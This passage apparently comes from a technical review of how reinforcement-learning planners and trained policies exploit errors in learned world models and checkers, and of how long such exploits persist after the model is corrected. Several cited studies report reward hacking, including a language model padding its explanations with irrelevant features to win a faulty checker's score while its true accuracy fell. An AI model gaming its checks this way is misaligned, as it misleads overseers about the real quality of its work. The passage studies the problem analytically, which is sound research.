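Random reversals hurt best-of-32 most when correct answers are rare. If 2 of 32 answers are right and the checker reverses 10% of its verdicts, it accepts 1.8 right answers and 3 wrong ones on average, and the search can't tell them apart. In training, random reversals largely cancel out across questions because they follow no pattern that a policy could exploit. With the format-only checker, which makes the same mistake on every question, both methods lost most of their gains.

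These percentages have weaknesses. Hou trained with the correct checker only once for the main comparison, and measured training under 30% reversals on different questions. The percentages also describe robustness, not final accuracy. Best-of-32 still answered 53% of its questions correctly with 10% of verdicts reversed, while the trained models answered 42% and 46% of theirs. Hou cautions against comparing these accuracies directly because the question sets differed.

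Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, isolated the effect of recurring errors. They trained a small network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of errors constant. Before training, about 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong.

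When every problem had its own wrong answer, that share fell to 2.5%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, it averaged 16.0%. That average depended heavily on one run that ended at 56%, and the median was 11%. At the next higher learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. Li and colleagues trace the pattern to the shared weights. Each problem that accepts a wrong answer makes the network more likely to give it on other problems, and each problem that rejects it makes the network less likely to. When they gave each problem separate parameters, the number of problems that shared an error no longer mattered.

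The experiments did not include best-of-n, but its result follows from the setup. The checker accepts or rejects samples without ranking them, so best-of-n would return a random accepted sample, which would still be wrong about 12.8% of the time. The trained network therefore exploited isolated errors about a fifth as often as best-of-n would. It exploited the universal error far more than best-of-n would at the higher learning rate, and about equally at the lower one. At the two highest learning rates, however, training amplified even errors confined to a single problem.

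*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) gives an example with a larger language model. The model had to name the features that led an access-control program to allow or block a request. One faulty checker tested only whether the named features were sufficient to determine the decision, so naming irrelevant ones did not lower the score. Training with this checker raised its score to 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The model had learned to name about eight features when three were enough. The same training with a correct checker raised the true score to 0.87.

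Padding works on every prompt, so a policy can learn it once and use it everywhere. Best-of-n would also favor padded explanations, but it could choose only among those the starting model generated.

### What carries over to world models

Li and colleagues' result supports the earlier prediction that averaging protects an actor from scattered errors but not from recurring ones. An actor should get little protection from the error in the uncorrected model of Wall, which halved the effect of every move. A false opening in a single layout is closer to a wrong answer that the checker accepts for only one problem. But Li and colleagues used a tiny network on a task with 100 possible answers, and an actor in a world model may generalize differently between states.

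The best-of-n results are weaker evidence about planners such as CEM, because best-of-n is a much more limited search, similar to random shooting. CEM refits its distribution every round, so the distribution can end up far from where it started. If CEM narrows each of the 50 bell curves on Wall to a tenth of its original width, the probability density at the new center is at least $10^{50}$ times what it was. Best-of-n with the same 9,000 samples could increase a plan's probability at most 9,000-fold. A comparison in which best-of-n and reinforcement learning exploit a reward model equally could therefore understate how much a planner would exploit a world model.

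A language model's starting policy also gives sensible answers to most prompts, whereas CEM on Wall begins with random moves. Best-of-n is therefore closer to the agents that search around a trained policy's proposals.

Errors in learned dynamics also compound along an imagined path, and replanning can correct some of them. Neither compounding nor replanning occurs when a reward model scores a finished answer, so the curves fitted by Gao and colleagues cannot predict when a planner's or an actor's real return will start to fall.

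## How long an exploit lasts once the model is corrected or discarded

An exploit can last longer in a trained policy than in a planner. A planner computes each decision from the current model, so correcting the model can change its next decision. A trained policy's behavior is stored in its weights, which stay the same when engineers correct or delete the model. A policy that seldom exploits errors can therefore do more damage in the long run than a planner that often does.

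Suppose a planner exploits an error in the model in 5% of its decisions and an actor does so in 2%. If each makes 1,000 decisions before engineers correct the model, the planner makes 50 bad decisions and the actor makes 20. After the correction, the planner stops making them, but the unchanged actor makes another 20 in every 1,000 decisions, so its total reaches 50 after 1,500 more decisions.

### Unlearning a bad choice

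Suppose action A is worth 1.0 and action B is worth 0.5, but the learned model rates A correctly and B at 2.0. A planner that compares the two ratings chooses B. If engineers lower B's rating to 0.5, or to any other value below 1.0, the planner chooses A at its next decision.

An actor stores a number for each action, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities:

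$$\pi(B) = \frac{e^{\theta_B}}{e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B}}.$$

Suppose training in the uncorrected model has raised $\pi(B)$ to 0.99, and the actor now continues training in the corrected model. Each update follows the exact gradient of the expected return with a step size of 0.1. The difference $z=\theta_A-\theta_B$ then grows by

$$\Delta z = 2 \times 0.1 \times (1.0-0.5)\,\pi(A)\,\pi(B) = 0.1\,\pi(A)\,\pi(B).$$

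The first update adds only about 0.001, because $\pi(A)$ is 0.01. The difference starts at −4.6 and has to pass zero before the actor prefers A. Later updates are larger, and adding them up gives approximately

$$N \approx \frac{k - 1/k + 2\ln k}{0.1}$$

updates, where $k$ is the starting ratio of $\pi(B)$ to $\pi(A)$. With $k=99$, the actor needs about 1,080 updates. After 950 of them, it still chooses B 90% of the time. Without further training, it never switches.

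| Starting probability of B | Updates until the actor prefers A |
|---|---|
| 90% | 130 |
| 99% | 1,080 |
| 99.9% | 10,130 |

The more firmly an actor has learned an exploit, the longer it takes to unlearn. Learning this one from even odds took about 540 updates, half as many as unlearning it, because B's false advantage was 1.0 and A's real advantage is 0.5. These numbers are for plain gradient steps. Other training rules can be faster, and a bonus for varied choices, like Dreamer's, discourages such extreme probabilities.

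Restarting a policy's training can be quicker than having it unlearn an exploit. An actor reset to even odds would prefer A after a single update in the corrected model, although it would lose whatever else it had learned. The robot study *World-VLA-Loop* avoided unlearning by training new policies from the original starting point after it updated its video model.

If the model is discarded, a planner can no longer plan, but an actor can carry on as before if it doesn't need the model to act. A Dreamer actor needs the part of the model that summarizes each observation. Correcting that part can change the actor's behavior without any training, though not necessarily for the better.

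### Acting on predictions or learning from them

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) argue in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* that a model's accuracy may matter less if an agent uses the model only to choose actions than if it also updates a policy or value function from the model's predictions. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, a planner will try it, and the failed attempt provides the data needed to correct the model.

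In the example, suppose each try of B moves the model's rating of B a tenth of the way toward the observed return of 0.5. The planner abandons B after 11 tries and loses a total of 5.5 compared with choosing A. If the actor instead learned from real returns, with one decision per update and the same average progress as before, it would lose about 513 before it preferred A. Different learning rates would change both figures, but the actor also has to undo a strong stored preference for B that the planner never had.

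Van Hasselt and colleagues tested an agent that planned its actions in a small grid world with four rooms. The agent searched a learned table of transitions to a fixed depth and used values learned from real experience to judge what came after. With deeper search, it needed fewer steps to complete 100 episodes. Moves were deterministic, so the model could become accurate quickly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about recovery from a persistent error.

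In a second experiment, the agent used the model to generate transitions and updated its values from them. It learned more slowly than an agent that replayed real transitions, but caught up after about 2,000 episodes. When 20% of moves went in a random direction, the agent that learned from forward predictions did not reach the best policy. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest this may have been because their model sampled the next state and reward separately, which could produce combinations that never occur.

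Values learned from generated transitions can also grow without limit, even if every predicted transition is right. The paper gives an example with two states whose estimated values are $w$ and $2w$. All rewards are zero, so the correct $w$ is zero. If the two states are equally likely to come next and the discount is 0.99, the expected discounted value of the next state is $1.485w$. An update from the first state increases $w$, and an update from the second reduces it by about twice as much. If more than 68% of updates start from the first state, $w$ grows indefinitely. In real experience, each state would occur half the time, and updates in that proportion would bring $w$ to zero.

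This instability differs from exploitation, but it also leaves errors in the stored values after the model is gone. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that the instability need not occur in practice. They compared two agents on 26 Atari games: one that replayed real experience, and SimPLe, whose policy learned only from a model's predictions. After 100,000 steps in each game, the replay agent's median score was about 25% higher. The agents differed in other ways, so exploitation may not explain the gap.

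### Devalued rewards in animals

Psychologists developed a test for whether an animal computes a choice from its expected outcome or relies on a stored value. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) describe the usual procedure in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food compartment to get a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets less attractive, for example by feeding the rats beforehand or pairing the food with illness. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but deliver no food, so the rats cannot learn from the new outcome.

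A rat that no longer wants the pellet should press the lever less if it works out what pressing leads to. If it relies on a stored value for pressing, it should keep pressing, because that value doesn't specify the outcome. Moderately trained rats press less, but rats trained extensively with one lever and one reward keep pressing at about the old rate.

Rats that lose dopamine input to the dorsolateral striatum continue to respond to devaluation even after extensive training. Damage to any of several other areas, including the prelimbic cortex, makes rats ignore devaluation even after moderate training. Daw and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of two systems, one that searches through possible outcomes and one that stores values. They propose that the brain relies on whichever system's estimates are less uncertain.

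Extensive training does not always produce persistent behavior. Rats that learned two actions for two different rewards remained sensitive to devaluation. Daw and colleagues attribute this to the more complex task, which leaves less experience for each action and so hurts the stored values more than the search. In their simulations, the same rule favored search over stored values for actions close to the reward, though they consider the animal evidence for this weaker.

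The rats' behavior closely parallels the case of a planner and an actor, but there are differences. The rats learned their stored values from real food rather than a faulty model, and the experimenters changed the reward rather than correcting a prediction. The softmax actor persists because training has made one probability extreme, whereas Daw and colleagues attribute the rats' persistence to a change in which system controls behavior.

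Stored behavior can still change with direct experience. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, extensively trained actions persist after their outcome is devalued only in tests that withhold the outcome. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* also says the habitual system cannot adjust until it experiences the consequences of its behavior. Psychologists disagree about how sharply to separate the habitual and goal-directed systems, and *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* recommends asking which parts of a habit depend on goals.

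### The same test for artificial agents

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) adapted the devaluation test for agents with learned models. An agent first learns that one target is worth 4 and another 2. The first target's reward then drops to 1, and the agent trains only in a small area around that target, which it cannot leave. To pass, the agent must use what it learns there to head for the second target from everywhere else.

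Wan and colleagues tested the planner PlaNet and the actor-based DreamerV2 on a simulated two-jointed arm. Both failed to adapt when the reward changed. When the agents kept all their old experience, it continued to inflate the first target's predicted reward. When that experience was cleared at the change, DreamerV2's model learned the new reward but forgot the rewards elsewhere, and PlaNet's results were similar. A planner can respond immediately to a corrected model, but neither agent's model was fully corrected in these tests.

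*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) removes old experience only from the area where new experience arrives. With this method, the reward model became accurate enough throughout the relevant area, and both PlaNet and DreamerV2 came close to the best possible return. An actor can therefore recover if it keeps training in a model that is being corrected. The test does not show how far DreamerV2's actor lagged behind its model, because both were learning at the same time. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) made both kinds of agent adapt faster by dividing the model into parts.

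In *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) updated a model after every step and planned with the latest version. Their agent learned six robot-arm tasks in sequence. The model was a wide, shallow network, and each update solved directly for the weights affected by the new observation, using statistics from all earlier data. This let the model learn new tasks without forgetting old ones.

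The table compares their planner with other planners that used deep networks as models, and with SAC, which trains a policy on real experience. The shortfall is the average gap between an agent's success rate on its current task and 100%, so a lower figure means the agent adapted faster.

| Agent | Final success on all six tasks | Average shortfall while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, model updated at every step | 72.9% | 27.6% |
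| Planner, deep model trained on all past data | 73.1% | 31.0% |
| Planner, deep model trained on current task only | 24.9% | 37.7% |
| SAC, trained on all past data | 41.5% | 77.6% |
| SAC, trained on current task only | 0.7% | 67.7% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that SAC's stored policy and values were hard to adapt to new tasks. This agrees with the two-action example, but the planners also had an advantage because they were given each task's reward function. SAC also did not train inside a model, so the comparison measures adaptation to new goals, not recovery from an exploit. The third planner shows that updating a model for one task can damage its predictions for others. *RENEW* (2026) describes a similar risk when engineers repair a model with preference labels, because training on inaccurate imagined transitions can overwrite predictions that were already correct.

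### What happens after a repair

CEM, a planner with no weights of its own to update, roughly doubled its success rate after Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the Wall model on corrected data. This is the clearest case of a planner recovering without being retrained.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Case of Mistaken Identity*, repaired a robot video model that often moved the arm correctly but showed the object ending up where a different action would have put it. They used the model to choose among four short action sequences proposed by a policy that stayed the same. The table shows success rates in a simulator for their four main tests. In the last column, the simulator itself evaluates all four proposals.

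| Test | Policy alone | Original model chooses | Repaired model chooses | Simulator chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.8% | 79.9% | 83.1% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 61.9% | 60.7% | 67.8% | 73.6% |
| 3 | 62.6% | 61.3% | 65.6% | 72.8% |
| 4 | 63.7% | 62.0% | 66.7% | 73.3% |

Repairing the model improved the choices without any change to the policy. This improvement is weak evidence about exploitation, however, because the original model's scores barely correlated with real outcomes (rank correlation 0.06 in the last test), so choosing by them was close to choosing at random.

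Zhou and colleagues also trained policies in the original and repaired models and tested them on a real robot. The policies trained in the original model succeeded in 46.0% of 200 trials, and those trained in the repaired model in 76.5%. This shows how much a model's errors can affect what a policy learns. But the two sets of policies were trained separately, so the difference does not measure how quickly a policy that had learned to exploit the original model's errors would recover if trained further in the repaired one.

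Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, studied RP1, a system that falls between a planner and an actor. RP1 is a network that, like LePlanner, learns to revise plans through a frozen model, so it can learn to exploit the model's errors. It differs from LePlanner in that it scores its plans using a critic's estimates. On Cube, one model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the gripper had missed it.

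Sommer and Schilling recorded the failures of RP1, the trained planner, then fine-tuned the model on them and retrained RP1. They measured success on a scale where 0 is the result of doing nothing and 100 is perfect. The score rose from 83.4 to 88.6 after one round with the model LeWM, and from 66.6 to 84.8 after two rounds with the model PLDM. False grasps became much less common with LeWM. Because both the model and the planner changed, we can't tell from these scores how long the old planner's behavior would have lasted. Sommer and Schilling note that RP1 has to be retrained for each model, whereas a hand-designed planner does not.

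To test persistence directly, an experimenter could save an actor that has learned an exploit, correct the model, and continue training the actor in the corrected model. Testing the actor after every few updates would show how long the exploit lasts. The experimenter could also run CEM on the same corrected model, and train a new actor from scratch to see whether starting over is faster.

### What planners carry forward

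Many planners reuse part of their previous search at the next decision. The CEM planner that Liu and colleagues use starts each search from the unused part of its previous plan and carries over some of the best sequences it has found. After a correction, the model gives an old exploit a low score, but the search may still get stuck near it. If a better plan requires a move at least three standard deviations from the old one, about two thirds of 300-sample rounds would include no such move. The search can get there gradually if the plans in between also score better. Engineers can avoid the problem by clearing the stored plan when they correct the model.

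Errors are harder to remove from a critic, which spreads them during training and can preserve them after engineers correct the model's predictions. Suppose a planner looks three steps ahead on Wall and uses a critic to value the end of each plan. From ten steps away, no plan reaches the door, so the corrected model's predictions don't include a collision with the frame. If the critic still overrates the states near the frame, the planner will head for them.

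Close to the frame, the corrected model does predict the collision, and the agent might turn back and then approach again. Wan and colleagues observed something similar in a simple grid world. One of their agents planned a single step ahead and updated its stored value only for its current state. After the first target's reward fell, it mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. An agent with no model kept going to the first target and earned the reduced reward. Wan and colleagues believe that MuZero's poor results on an earlier version of the test have a related cause.

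A policy can also learn a planner's exploit through distillation, which trains the policy to imitate the planner's choices. Suppose the planner chose B 1,000 times before the model was corrected and chooses A afterward. A policy that reproduces the frequencies in its training data will prefer B until the data contains more than 1,000 choices of A, unless engineers remove the old choices of B. Sommer and Schilling describe a trained planner, L2O-MPC, that learns to search by imitating a conventional planner with a larger budget. Any exploit in the conventional planner's examples could likewise persist in the trained network.

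Learning from the real outcomes of a planner's choices has the opposite effect, because each choice of B comes with its actual return of 0.5, which is evidence against B. The same recordings of a failed exploit can therefore teach a policy to repeat the exploit if it learns to copy the actions, or discourage the exploit if it learns to obtain higher returns.

### Real experience and testing before use

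An actor's exploit can be temporary if the agent keeps learning from the real environment. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) reports that in DreamerV3, the data the policy collects correct the model in the states the policy tends to visit. Agents trained only on recorded data lack this feedback, and their policies can get worse as training continues. *Rollback* (2026) corrects the model with real transitions throughout training.

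Until the model is corrected, a planner's exploit can last as long as an actor's, as it did in Aguilar Martín's cart task. Gathering real data also means acting on some of the bad decisions, which may be unacceptable if a collision would damage a robot.

One practical benefit of a trained policy's persistence is that engineers can test its behavior before use and know that it will not change afterward. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, state that newly trained weights for a robot require validation before release. If a fixed policy passes 300 independent trials without clipping the door frame, engineers can be 95% confident that it clips the frame in less than 1% of similar situations. They can test a planner in the same way if its model and settings stay fixed. But each update to the model can change the planner's behavior in situations it used to handle well, so the earlier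 test results may not hold for the updated planner.
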